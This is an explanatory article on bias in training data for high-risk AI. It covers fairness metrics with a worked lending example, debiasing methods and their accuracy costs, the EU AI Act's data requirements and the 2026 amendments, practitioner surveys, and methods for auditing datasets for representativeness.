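# Representative training data and bias mitigation in high-risk AI: what debiasing changes and what it costs in accuracy

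## Biased data, fairness measures and accuracy: the basic ideas

Bias mitigation, or debiasing, is the practice of changing a machine-learning model, its data or its outputs so that the results differ less between groups of people. The groups are usually defined by a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex, race, age or nationality on which discrimination law forbids unjustified differences. Debiasing matters most in high-risk AI, meaning AI used where errors can seriously harm health, safety or rights, such as in credit, hiring, benefits and medicine. EU law also defines "high-risk AI" as a legal category. Research on debiasing grew out of the fact that a model can be highly accurate on average and still discriminate systematically against particular groups, a point restated in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026).

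Most of the models in question are classifiers. A classifier uses known facts about a person, called features, to predict an outcome that is not yet known, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan. Developers train it on past cases where the outcome was recorded, and they call that outcome the label. The model usually produces a score, which a threshold turns into a yes or a no.

### Training, validation and test data

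Developers divide their past cases into three sets. They use the training set to fit the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers. They use the validation set to compare versions of the model and choose the settings that training does not fix, such as how complex the model may become. They hold back the test set until the end, then use it to estimate how the finished model will do on unfamiliar cases. Someone who instead tries fifty versions on the test set and keeps the best has chosen it partly for luck. The EU's AI Act separates the sets by purpose in much the same way, in the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. *Article 10*, on the site artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets quality criteria for all three sets in high-risk systems.

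A random split guards against luck but not against a fault that all three sets share. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) distinguishes the development population, from which the data come, from the use population, the people the system will be used on. A difference between the data a model was built on and the data it meets in use is called distribution shift, and a model that tests well may perform worse because of it. In face analysis, for example, darker-skinned women made up 7.4% of the images in Adience, a common public benchmark (a test collection), and 4.4% in another, IJB-A, so software that failed on their faces lost very little of its overall score.

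### Five ways in which data can mislead

Most people use "unrepresentative data" to mean that a group is under-sampled. Suresh and Guttag tell a story about an engineer whose smile detector misses more smiles on women's faces than on men's. She collects many more pictures of women, and the detector improves. Representativeness is how closely a dataset matches the population on which the system will be used. It differs from balance, which means equal numbers per group. A group that forms 5% of the population will form 5% of a perfectly representative sample, and that may still be too few cases to learn from.

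Extra cases help less when each one carries little information. Some borrowers have "thin" credit files, with few loans or few years of history, so the features describe them poorly. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, linked the credit records of 50 million US consumers to demographic and mortgage data, and found that a widely used score predicted default 7% to 9% less well for minority or low-income mortgage applicants. Training a separate model for each group did little to close the gap, and neither did changing how much each group counted in training. Differences in the make-up of the files, including how thin they were, explained roughly half of the gap.

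Label bias is systematic error, differing by group, in the recorded outcome that a model is trained to predict. A colleague of the smile engineer trains a model to predict which job candidates are suitable, using ratings that human assessors gave to earlier candidates. The model favours men. He copies her remedy and collects many more records of women, but the bias remains because the new records contain the same biased ratings.

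Data can also accurately record an unequal world. In 2018 women led 5% of Fortune 500 companies, so an image search for "CEO" that returned 5% women would have been accurate, but whether it should return that result is a separate question. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that whether a recorded difference between groups counts as historical bias depends on a prior assumption. Someone who believes the groups should in principle be equal in the relevant respect will treat the gap as a distortion, while someone who takes the records at face value will treat it as legitimate grounds for unequal decisions, and more data will not settle their disagreement.

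The last problem, called the selective labels problem, is that outcomes are often known only for people who were selected. D'Amour encountered it while consulting for a microlender (*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, 2025). When loan officers approved an applicant whom the model would have refused, the repayment record showed who was right. When they refused an applicant whom the model would have approved, there was no loan and so no repayment record. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston et al., 2021) explains that lenders commonly respond with "reject inference", which estimates the missing outcomes. The estimates are only as accurate as the assumption used to relate refused applicants to accepted ones.

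Under-sampling gets the most attention of these faults, but it may not deserve it. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) deliberately introduced faults into the training data of seven datasets and left the test data unchanged. They then measured the gap between two groups in the share of positive cases that the model recognised. Removing every member of the disadvantaged group from training widened that gap significantly in only two of eight comparisons. In a census dataset on income, for example, the gap between men and women grew from 8 percentage points to 21. In that dataset, switching a fifth of women's favourable labels to unfavourable ones widened the gap by the same amount, and switching all of them widened it to 55 points. However, the researchers treated the original labels as sound, although those labels may also be biased.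 Most of the datasets were also small tables in which the same features may well predict the outcome similarly for everyone. Examples of each group could matter far more for a face detector or a skin-disease classifier.

Label bias is also harder for an auditor to detect than under-sampling, which can be checked by counting the people in each group. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* calls label biases "fundamentally unobservable" from observational data alone, since a lower recorded rate of disease in one group may reflect better health or missed diagnoses. Doctors would have to re-examine cases or run a dedicated study to find out which.

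Deleting the protected attribute from the data rarely removes these biases, because other features, called proxies, still carry information about it. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in the textbook chapter *Classification*, give the example of browsing history. A visit to one website is almost no help in predicting a person's sex, but hundreds of visits together can predict it well. In the income data that Ceccon and colleagues used, the remaining features were enough, given a random man and a random woman, to tell which was which 93% of the time. Label bias did the most harm in datasets with strong proxies like these, where a model can identify the group whose labels are biased.

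### Measuring fairness: one lender, two groups

Suppose a lender's model assesses 100 applicants from Group A and 100 from Group B. In Group A, 50 people would repay a loan, and in Group B, 30 would. A group's base rate is the share of its members who truly have the outcome being predicted, so the base rates here are 50% and 30%. The model approves 50 people in Group A, 40 of whom would repay, and 30 in Group B, 24 of whom would repay.

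| Measure | How to compute it | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | approved ÷ all applicants | 50% (50 of 100) | 30% (30 of 100) |
| True positive rate | approved repayers ÷ all repayers | 80% (40 of 50) | 80% (24 of 30) |
| False positive rate | approved defaulters ÷ all defaulters | 20% (10 of 50) | 8.6% (6 of 70) |
| False discovery rate | approved defaulters ÷ all approved | 20% (10 of 50) | 20% (6 of 30) |
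| Accuracy | correct decisions ÷ all decisions | 80% (80 of 100) | 88% (88 of 100) |

Demographic parity holds when each group receives the favourable decision at the same rate. If Ŷ = 1 means an approval and G is the group, the condition is P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B). The model approves 50% of one group and 30% of the other, so it misses parity by 20 percentage points. Some people prefer to use the ratio of the two rates, which is 0.6 here, well below the 0.8 threshold of the "four-fifths rule" familiar from US debates about discrimination.

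Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, meaning that people who would repay are equally likely to get a loan in either group. The model meets this requirement exactly. Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates. With Y for the true outcome, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) must equal P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B) both for repayers (y = 1) and for defaulters (y = 0). The model fails this requirement because a defaulter in Group A is more than twice as likely to get a loan as a defaulter in Group B.

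The false discovery rate, which matters to the lender, is the share of people flagged by a model who are flagged wrongly. Here, it is the share of approved applicants who default. That share is the same in both groups, so the model is fair again by this measure. A related idea for scores is calibration by group. Among people with a score of 0.7, for example, 70% should repay in Group A and 70% in Group B.

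An applicants' association could therefore call the model unfair while the lender called it fair, and both calculations would be correct. *Fairness Definitions Explained* (Verma and Rubin, 2018) shows the same thing by applying many definitions to a single case. Better engineering will not remove the conflict entirely, because an imperfect model provably cannot satisfy all of these conditions at once when base rates differ.

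Each measure also leaves something out. Demographic parity requires equal selection rates, regardless of which applicants are approved. To adapt a hiring example from Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, suppose the lender keeps its careful choices in Group A but picks 50 people from Group B at random. Selection rates are now equal, but on average only 15 of the 50 chosen in Group B would repay. The other 35 would default and acquire a bad credit record.

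Summary figures can also hide differences between groups. One common figure, the average odds difference, is the average of the gap in true positive rates and the gap in false positive rates. For the lender it is 5.7 points. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a form that keeps the sign of each gap, so a 10-point gap in true positive rates in one direction and a 10-point gap in false positive rates in the other would average to zero.

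"Positive" means approval and repayment in this example, but many credit models predict default. Default is then the positive class, which swaps the meanings of false positive and false negative.

The lender in the example knows whether the refused applicants would have repaid, which no real lender knows. Selection rates can be calculated without outcomes, so *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that demographic parity can be estimated directly even when outcomes are missing. Calculating the false discovery rate requires outcomes only for approved borrowers, while calculating true and false positive rates and accuracy requires them for all applicants.

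Group B's true positive rate is also uncertain because it is based on only 30 people. The usual rough formula gives a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. Ferrara warns that fairness measures for small groups, especially those defined by several traits, such as older women of one ethnicity, often show violations that are mostly noise, and that a fixed threshold can miss real differences in large groups.

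### What "accuracy" leaves out

Accuracy is the share of predictions that match the label, P(Ŷ = Y). The lender's model scores 84% over both groups. Group B gets fewer loans but has the higher accuracy. High accuracy is easier to reach in Group B, since a model that refused everybody would be right about 70% of that group and only 50% of Group A. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the true positive rate and the true negative rate (the share of defaulters whom the model refuses). It is 80% for Group A and about 86% for Group B, while a model that refused everybody would score 50% in either group.

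Those figures all depend on where the lender sets the threshold, but AUC (area under the curve) does not. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves, and the area beneath it equals the probability that a randomly chosen repayer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen defaulter. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Blattner and Nelson's finding of 7% to 9% weaker prediction is a difference in AUC.

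Worst-group performance is the result for whichever group fares worst on the chosen measure, and it can be far below the average. In a test on celebrity photographs, *FairNet* (2025) reports an overall accuracy of about 95.7% and a worst-group accuracy of 82.1% for one version of a debiased model. Worst-group performance is also a useful check on gap measures, because a developer can narrow a gap by making results worse for the better-off group without helping the worse-off one, which is called levelling down. For example, turning eight correct decisions in Group B into errors would lower its accuracy to Group A's 80% and close the gap, but worst-group accuracy would still be 80%.

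All of these measures except the selection rate compare predictions with labels, which can be wrong. Suppose that six people in Group B whom the model refused had in fact repaid, but a clerical error recorded them as defaulters. Group B then has 36 repayers, of whom the model approved 24, so its true positive rate is 67% instead of 80%, and its accuracy is 82% instead of 88%. The model therefore does not satisfy equal opportunity, although the table suggested that it did.

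The same reasoning casts doubt on the idea that fairness must reduce accuracy. Researchers usually search for the most accurate model that keeps some gap between groups small, and adding a limit to a search can't raise the best score. Yet according to *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), several projects have improved both fairness and accuracy by collecting more data or by allowing for bias in the data they had. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) builds on an earlier study, which argued that accuracy figures are misleading when the test labels are as biased as the training labels. When that study simulated fair labels for the test set, fairness and accuracy rose together. The simulation is the weak point, because somebody must first decide what the fair labels would have been.

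### Correcting before, during or after training

Pre-processing changes the training data before anyone fits a model. Reweighting, the simplest method, gives training examples different weights so that group and outcome are no longer associated in the weighted data. Data augmentation adds altered or synthetic examples. A more ambitious method transforms the features until they carry no information about the protected attribute. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan explain that no model trained on the transformed features alone can then recover that attribute. The developer can share the transformed data without knowing which model others will build.

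In-processing changes how the model is trained by adding a fairness condition or penalty to the training objective. One example is adversarial debiasing, which trains the model together with a second model that predicts the protected attribute, and penalises the first model when the second succeeds. Because training optimises accuracy and fairness together, in-processing can give the best combination of the two. However, it requires access to the raw data and the training code, and *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) adds that such methods can require a lot of computation and be limited to one type of model.

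Post-processing adjusts a trained model's outputs without changing the model, most simply by setting a different approval threshold for each group. It suits a bank that has bought a scoring system whose internal workings it cannot inspect. The usual objection is that it openly treats people differently by group when the decision is made.

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan compare ways of setting loan approval thresholds using US credit scores from 2003 for 174,047 people, assuming that a bad loan costs six times what a good one earns. A single threshold for everyone made more profit than thresholds chosen for equalized odds, which made more than thresholds chosen for demographic parity. Under demographic parity, the false positive rate among Black applicants was more than three times that among Asian applicants, so equal approval rates came with very unequal shares of loans going to people who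 would fall behind. Barocas and colleagues could adjust the thresholds but not retrain the score, and they caution that the loss of profit may look larger than necessary.

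## What EU law requires of training data, and what practitioners report

EU law gives a European lender little guidance on choosing between those thresholds. The AI Act requires companies to check the data behind a high-risk system for bias and to act on what they find, but it lets them decide how to measure bias and how much accuracy to give up to reduce it.

The Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A deployer uses the system. A bank that buys a credit-scoring system is a deployer, while a bank that builds one for itself is both provider and deployer. A system can count as high-risk under Annex III or Annex I. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including hiring, credit scoring and decisions on public benefits. Annex I lists product-safety laws, such as the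 one on medical devices, and AI in products covered by those laws can also be high-risk.

### The duties in Article 10

Under Article 10 of the AI Act, as amended and published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, providers must keep track of where their training, validation and test data came from, how the data were labelled and cleaned, and what they assume the data measure. Article 10(2)(f) also requires them to examine the data for biases that could endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law. They must take particular care where a system's outputs influence its future inputs, as when a lender uses a model to choose who gets a loan and therefore who has a repayment record. Article 10(2)(g) requires "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" these biases, but does not require providers to eliminate them.

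Under Article 10(3), the data must be relevant and "sufficiently representative". They must also be complete and error-free "to the best extent possible". "Sufficiently" means well enough for the system's intended purpose. "To the best extent possible" concerns effort, which is sensible because nobody can rule out label bias by inspecting the records. The Commission's non-binding online summary of the article omits both qualifiers and so describes a duty that few real datasets could meet.

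*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (Osborne Clarke, 2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, defines the intended purpose as the use that the provider has in mind, including its specific context and conditions. Providers therefore have some control over which population their data must represent. A company that offers a CV-screening tool for graduate jobs in Spain can use less varied data than one that offers the same tool for any job in the EU. Employers elsewhere can at least tell from the narrower description that the tool may not suit their applicants.

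The data must also have "appropriate statistical properties", including for the groups of people whom the system will assess. This could help small minorities, because a regulator could argue that even a representative sample lacks these properties if it includes too few of their members for the system to learn from. But Article 10 sets no minimum number. A provider may combine several datasets to meet the standard, so a developer could add records from a second hospital if the first one's patients were too alike.

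Article 10(4) addresses distribution shift without using the term. The data must take into account the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system will be used, as far as the intended purpose requires. A provider that trained a diagnostic model at one university hospital may need other data before selling it to rural clinics.

Data can meet all these standards and still be biased. A bank's complete and correct record of its past lending decisions would be representative and free of errors even if its loan officers had treated one group unfairly. The examination required by Article 10(2)(f) should detect that bias, but the article provides no method for distinguishing unfair differences between groups from legitimate ones.

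The examination is even harder for a provider that did not train the model. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo on a hypothetical hiring system that uses another company's language model to read CVs, score candidates and help draw up a shortlist. The provider of the hiring system remains legally responsible, but the model's developer may withhold the information the provider needs to show compliance. The team turned Articles 9 to 15 into a checklist of questions for developers but has not yet evaluated it empirically.

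### An "appropriate" level of accuracy

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout its life. The provider must declare the accuracy level and metrics in the instructions for use. The article sets no minimum level, and the Commission's only task is to encourage others to develop benchmarks and measurement methods.

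In the earlier lending example, the model approved 50% of Group A and 30% of Group B, with an overall accuracy of 84%. Suppose equalising the approval rates lowers accuracy to 80%. Article 10 does not by itself rule out the original model, because it does not require equal approval rates, and Article 15 does not by itself rule out the adjusted one, because it does not specify how accurate a credit model must be. The original model also had identical true positive rates in the two groups, so its provider could adopt equal opportunity as its measure and truthfully report no gap on that measure.

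Article 9, on risk management, comes closest to a rule for this trade-off. In Osborne Clarke's copy, it requires the provider to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, and to strike an "appropriate balance" in meeting the Act's requirements. The remaining risk must be acceptable, but the article does not specify to whom. Providers must also test the system against metrics and thresholds they set beforehand, which should stop them from trying several fairness measures and reporting the one that looks best. Article 13 requires the instructions to include results for particular groups, but only "when appropriate".

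There is a good case for leaving the measure open, because the common fairness measures conflict when base rates differ and a fixed limit on the gap between groups could encourage levelling down. But open wording also lets two providers publish figures that nobody can compare, and leaves a regulator who finds a correction too weak with no numerical limit to cite. The Act also has no explicit test like the less discriminatory alternative in US disparate-impact law, under which the question is whether another practice would serve the same business need with a smaller adverse effect on a protected group.

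### Sensitive data for bias testing

A lender cannot compare approval rates by ethnic origin unless it knows or can estimate the origin of each applicant. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, classes data on ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation as "special categories of personal data", which companies may process only on limited grounds. Sex, age and nationality are not special categories, so comparing approval rates by these raises fewer legal difficulties.

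The original AI Act made an exception in Article 10(5), which allowed providers of high-risk systems to use special categories to detect and correct bias. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, deleted that paragraph and moved the exception to a new Article 4a. The official text, available in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), permits such processing only where it is "strictly necessary" and only on six conditions:

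1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
2. The provider limits re-use of the data by technical means and protects them with up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
3. Only authorised people have access, under strict controls and with a record of that access.
4. No other party receives or sees the data.
5. The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or at the end of their retention period if that comes first.
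6. The provider's records explain why it needed these data and why others would not have been enough.

The conditions in the old Article 10(5) were almost word for word the same. The main change is that Article 4a(2) extends the exception to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models, if they are looking for the same serious kinds of bias. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) gives the example of tools that score applications for public permits or licences, where bias can shut some groups out of a service.

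This should make a practical difference to a bank that bought its scoring system. The bank deals with the applicants and holds their repayment records, and it may now check whether the system works equally well for different ethnic groups. Deployers are often best placed to notice a disparity in use, but Article 4a(2) "does not create any obligation" to detect or correct bias.

Some of the conditions may also hinder good testing. The ban on sharing, read literally, would keep the data from outside auditors and researchers. The deletion rule requires a provider to delete the data once it has corrected the bias, but the correction may stop working when the applicants change, and the provider would then have to collect the data again.

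The Commission published its draft of the amendments on 19 November 2025 (*AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*, Osborne Clarke, 2026). The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor responded with a joint opinion on 20 January 2026. They wanted to keep the test of strict necessity, with a clearly defined scope and robust safeguards, according to *EDPB-EDPS Issue Joint Opinion on Simplifying AI Rule Implementation* (National Law Review, 2026). The final text keeps the test and applies all six conditions to everyone who relies on the exception. The scope is less clear, because the exception is no longer limited to high-risk systems and now depends largely on how serious the possible bias is, which each company must first judge for itself.

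The authorities had mixed success with their other objections. They wanted providers to keep registering Annex III systems that the providers consider not to be high-risk. The law still requires this, though providers have to submit less information. The authorities also wanted companies to remain responsible for their staff's understanding of AI. Companies must still support it but need not guarantee any particular level. Legislators postponed the high-risk rules despite the authorities' concern about the effect on fundamental rights, though the authorities accepted that there were objective reasons for the delay.

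### Later deadlines and late standards

Article 10 was originally due to apply to Annex III systems from August 2026. Under the adopted text, the requirements for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The permission in Article 4a applies earlier, so that providers can start looking for bias before they are required to.

The Act's requirements apply to a high-risk system placed on the market before its compliance date only if its design later changes significantly. A credit model that went on sale in November 2027 and kept its design could remain exempt from Article 10 indefinitely. Its vendor would have a reason to avoid a major redesign, including one that would make the model fairer. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities, such as a welfare agency's risk model, must comply by 2 August 2030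 even if the design stays the same.

It is also uncertain how far Articles 9 to 15 will apply to medical AI. The Commission may limit how far they apply to certain Annex I products where product law already gives equivalent protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify which products and which requirements.

Late technical standards were one reason for the postponement. A harmonised standard is a detailed specification that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once a reference to the standard is published in the Official Journal of the European Union, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. Standards on bias and dataset quality would be the obvious place to specify how a provider can show that its data are "sufficiently representative". In July 2026, a text published in the Official Journal still cited the delay in preparing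 standards as a reason why compliance had been more burdensome than expected. The amended Act requires the Commission to request further standards without undue delay for companies that must follow both the AI Act and product law, and it provides for Commission guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15. Without these standards or guidelines, a provider has to interpret Article 10 itself and defend that interpretation to a regulator.

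### What practitioners report

In two studies, a research group at the University of Amsterdam asked people who build or check these systems about their work. The group collected the answers before Article 10 applied to anyone, so the studies show how companies were preparing but not how well they will comply.

For *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (2026), Wang, Groth and colleagues interviewed 14 practitioners in the EU for about an hour each between April and December 2025. Ten worked with data or models in banking, health, retail and other industries, and four had legal or compliance roles in auditing. The researchers recruited them mainly through professional contacts and industry events. The interviews included three scenarios: a model that performs badly for one subgroup, a dataset of unclear origin and a forthcoming audit.

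Many participants said subgroup performance was one of their hardest problems once a system was in use. Good average results could hide large drops for particular groups, and retraining alone did not fix them. Teams needed new data, different features or special tests, which were hard to justify when a deadline was near. A data scientist at a large bank called the result "a negotiation rather than a quality decision". Participants also said that fairness fixes could lower overall accuracy, and several said the fixes rarely came with clear criteria for when they were good enough. The Act supplies no such criteria either, so teams can easily end up deciding based on the business's wish to launch on time.

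Participants also had trouble proving what they had done. They could produce accuracy checks, basic records of where data came from and examples of bias tests, but many admitted that they would struggle to document the whole path from data collection to the working model. One data scientist at a bank, who spent weeks each year on a 200-page compliance report, joked that reconstructing a single dataset's history would mean chasing five teams and seven tools. Teams commonly tested fairness with improvised scripts, and no organisation reported having a unified set of bias tools that would satisfy Article 10. Compliance therefore seems hardest to prove for the duties on data origin, data preparation and checking for bias.

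The interviews also suggest that some companies would find it hard to meet Article 4a's conditions on deletion and access, although the researchers did not ask about the article. Participants repeatedly said that they could not reliably delete a person's data, because traces remained in derived features, old datasets and trained models. Some teams under pressure had broken company policy by giving staff broad access to data.

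Wang, Groth and colleagues had no access to company systems and could not check these accounts. Fourteen interviews can reveal what kinds of problem exist, but not how common they are. The group's other study gives some idea of that. Wang, Irion and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality*, analysed an online survey of 185 practitioners in 24 EU countries. They began recruiting in November 2024 by sending the survey to contacts at more than 50 organisations and encouraging them to pass it on. Respondents could select several problems from a list:

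| Problem with data | Share reporting it | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Missing critical values | 43% | 36–50% |
| Lack of documentation | 41% | 34–48% |
| Privacy issues | 37% | 30–44% |
| Incorrect values | 33% | 27–40% |
| Bias | 30% | 24–37% |

The documentation figure fits the interviews, but the survey cannot show which legal duties people find hard to prove they have met, because the researchers avoided mentioning compliance obligations in case respondents gave the answers they thought they should. The confidence intervals account only for chance, not for the survey's spread through professional networks, which brought in many people from very large organisations. The 30% figure for bias could be well below the true share, because teams that never compare results between groups may not know they have a problem.

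Respondents who worked to ensure fair representation of groups were more likely to report bias as an unsolved problem. The correlation was 0.58, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Wang, Irion and colleagues think teams probably adopt such measures where bias is most visible or severe, and people who look for bias are also more likely to find it. A survey taken at one moment cannot separate these explanations or establish that the work is useless or makes bias worse. That would require measuring the same systems before and after the work.

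In the survey, practitioners who worked with legal teams were familiar with an average of 3.8 aspects of the rules on personal data, against 1.9 for those who did not, and felt responsible for more of them. The researchers recommend giving every machine-learning project a named legal contact, which would be cheap to try. However, the difference may reflect industry rather than legal support. Engagement with these rules was also much higher in healthcare, the public sector and recruitment than in manufacturing or retail, and companies in heavily regulated industries may be more likely both to employ lawyers and to train their engineers in the law.

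## How datasets are audited for representativeness and bias

An auditor examines the records, often before anyone has trained a model on them. Article 10 of the AI Act requires this examination but leaves the procedure to the provider. A sensible auditor first counts who is in the data, then checks the quality of the information about them, and finally repeats both steps on the validation and test sets.

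### Who is in the data

The auditor first decides which population the data should resemble. Maghool and Ceravolo (2026) argue in *The Gold in Bias* that bias has meaning only relative to a chosen goal or reference. A lender could compare its records with all adults in its region, with everyone who applies for a loan there, or with its own past applicants. Its own applicants are the easiest to count, but that group omits people who never applied because they expected a refusal.

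Suppose the lender chooses everyone in the region who applies for a loan, and has 1,000 training records:

| Age | Share of reference population | Expected records | Actual records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 30% | 300 | 360 |
| 35 to 54 | 40% | 400 | 420 |
| 55 and over | 30% | 300 | 220 |

The chi-squared test measures how far the actual counts (O) are from the expected counts (E). For each group, the auditor squares the difference, divides by the expected count and adds up the results: χ² = Σ(O − E)²/E. Here, χ² is 12 + 1 + 21.3 = 34.3. With three groups, random samples from the reference population would give a χ² above 5.99 only 5% of the time, so chance is a poor explanation for the shortage of older people.

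The result depends heavily on the number of records. With 100 records and the same percentages, χ² would be 3.4 and the dataset would pass. With a million records, even a trivial difference would fail. The auditor should therefore also report the size of the gap. Here, people aged 55 and over make up 22% of the records instead of 30%, a shortfall of about a quarter.

Unlike chi-squared, the Wasserstein distance takes the order of the age bands into account. It measures the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. Correcting the lender's data would mean moving 6% of the records from the youngest band to the middle one and 8% from the middle band to the oldest, a distance of 0.14 bands per record. If the only error were that 8% of the records were in the youngest band instead of the oldest, the distance would be 0.16, or 0.08 if those records were in the middle band.

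The auditor then counts combinations of attributes, because each attribute can look right on its own while a combination is almost absent. A dataset of 1,000 people could be half women and half over 50, yet include only 20 women over 50. Two sexes, five age bands and six ethnic groups make 60 combinations, so a dataset of that size would average fewer than 17 people in each. Deciding in advance which combinations matter helps, because an auditor who checks all 60 is likely to find some large gaps by chance.

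### What the data record about them

Deleting records with missing values can change the makeup of a dataset. If income is missing for 2% of men and 20% of women, and the developer deletes those records, a dataset that was half women becomes 45% women. The auditor should compare missing values by group and count each group again after cleaning.

An auditor can check the labels by asking independent experts to relabel a random sample from each group. If the experts overturn 3% of the labels in one group and 12% in another, the labels are less reliable for the second group. But experts who share the original assessors' prejudices tend to confirm their mistakes.

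To find proxies, the auditor can train a model to predict the protected attribute from the other features. If the model succeeds, as it did on the census income data described earlier, those features contain proxies. The auditor can then remove features one at a time to see which ones the prediction depends on, although this may miss a proxy when many weaker ones together supply the same information.

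### Why test sets need more people than they seem to

The validation and test sets need the same checks. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets*, a guide for AI in pathology, advises developers to compare a test set's features with those of the target population, and each subset's features with those of the whole set. The mix of diagnoses may reasonably differ between age groups, for example, but the mix of slide scanners should not. If a hospital used its oldest scanner mainly for elderly patients, a tester could mistake the effect of a scanner fault for an effect of age.

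A test set can pass these checks and still be too small to measure errors in a minority group. Suppose a group makes up 2% of 10,000 test cases, which is 200 people, and 10% of those people are positive. The estimate of the group's true positive rate then depends on only 20 people. If the model recognises 16 of them, the estimate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval (Wilson) of about 58% to 92%.

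Such a test can easily miss a real gap. If the model's true positive rate were really 80% in this group and 90% for everyone else, a standard statistical test would detect the difference only about one time in five. A result of "no significant difference" therefore means little unless the auditor also reports the margin of error.

To reduce the margin to 5 points, the tester would need about 246 positive cases from the group, which means testing about 2,460 of its members. A random sample would have to include 123,000 people to contain that many members. It is usually cheaper to collect extra test cases from the small group, then weight each group by its real share of the population when calculating overall results.

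*Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* describes how hospital auditors tested two models intended to support advance care planning, in which patients discuss the treatment they would want if they became seriously ill. The auditors calculated the minimum sample sizes, then obtained labels from clinicians and combined them with the models' predictions and patients' demographic details. In all three care settings, one of the models tended to have a lower true positive rate for Hispanic or Latino men whose race was listed as "Other", which a comparison by sex alone could have missed.

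### Auditing a collection of faces

Photograph datasets often don't record age, sex or skin type, so an auditor has to label the images before counting the people in each group. Labelling by hand is expensive, and software makes mistakes. Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes (2025), in *Fairness is in the details*, developed a method that needs only 100 to 1,000 hand-labelled images and accounts for the software's errors in labelling the rest.

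They tried it on 10,000 computer-generated faces from a commercial supplier and on 1,500 images sampled from CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs. To check the method, they had three non-experts label every image by sex and skin type, and used the majority label for sex. The labellers rated skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (very fair skin that always burns) to type VI (black skin that rarely burns). They could hardly tell types III and IV apart, so the researchers merged them.

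An existing program, FairFace, identified sex correctly in 97% of the CelebA images and 94% of the generated ones. The researchers' own classifier for skin type was much less accurate. It was right for 76% of the generated faces and at most 65% of the CelebA faces, so counting its labels could be badly misleading.

Lafargue and colleagues compared each group's share of the dataset with a reference, which was 50% for each sex and worldwide figures for age and skin type. They also compared men with women inside the dataset, for instance to see whether type V skin was equally common in both. For each comparison, they ran a chi-squared test, a Wasserstein test and a test of means, and reported a difference if at least two of the three showed one.

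To allow for labelling errors in the comparison with the reference, the researchers added noise to the software's labels. For example, if the software was 90% accurate at identifying a skin type, they replaced a random 10% of its labels for that type with labels drawn from the reference distribution. They repeated this many times and used the median result. A difference that remains is less likely to come from the software's mistakes. When comparing men with women, they also swapped some people between the groups that the software had labelled as men and women.

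The correction made the audit much more lenient. Of 135 comparisons with the reference, 20 found no difference, up from 6 before the correction. The correction also changed 88 of the 126 comparisons between men and women, making 84 of them more lenient. On the generated faces, the corrected method still reported differences that the full set of hand labels did not support, in 4 of 75 comparisons with the reference and 11 of 70 between men and women. The comparisons between men and women seemed to need at least 1,000 hand-labelled images to give stable results.

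Among adults in CelebA, only those aged 40 to 59 appeared in roughly their worldwide proportion. About 73% of the women were in their twenties, compared with 36% of the men, so a developer would have found few older women to test software on. In the generated collection, women were 1.37 times as likely as men to have type I skin, and men were 1.41 times as likely as women to have type VI.

The generated collection also failed the comparison with worldwide skin types, but that is hard to call a fault because its supplier had aimed for nearly equal numbers of Caucasian, Asian, Hispanic and Black faces rather than a representative sample. The world population is also an odd reference for a product that will be used in one country.

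The researchers acknowledge that their comparison of men and women tends to favour the conclusion that the groups are alike. They chose this so that false alarms would not discourage people from using the method. That suits a developer's first check, but a regulator may worry more about missing a real shortage. Random noise also cannot fully correct errors that run mostly in one direction, such as labelling many type VI faces as type V.

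### Differences in face recognition errors

Auditors have to test software on faces to learn how often it makes mistakes, because counting the faces in a dataset does not measure this. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Buolamwini and Gebru, is the best-known early study of these mistakes. It compared how accurately commercial programs classified faces as male or female across combinations of sex and skin type.

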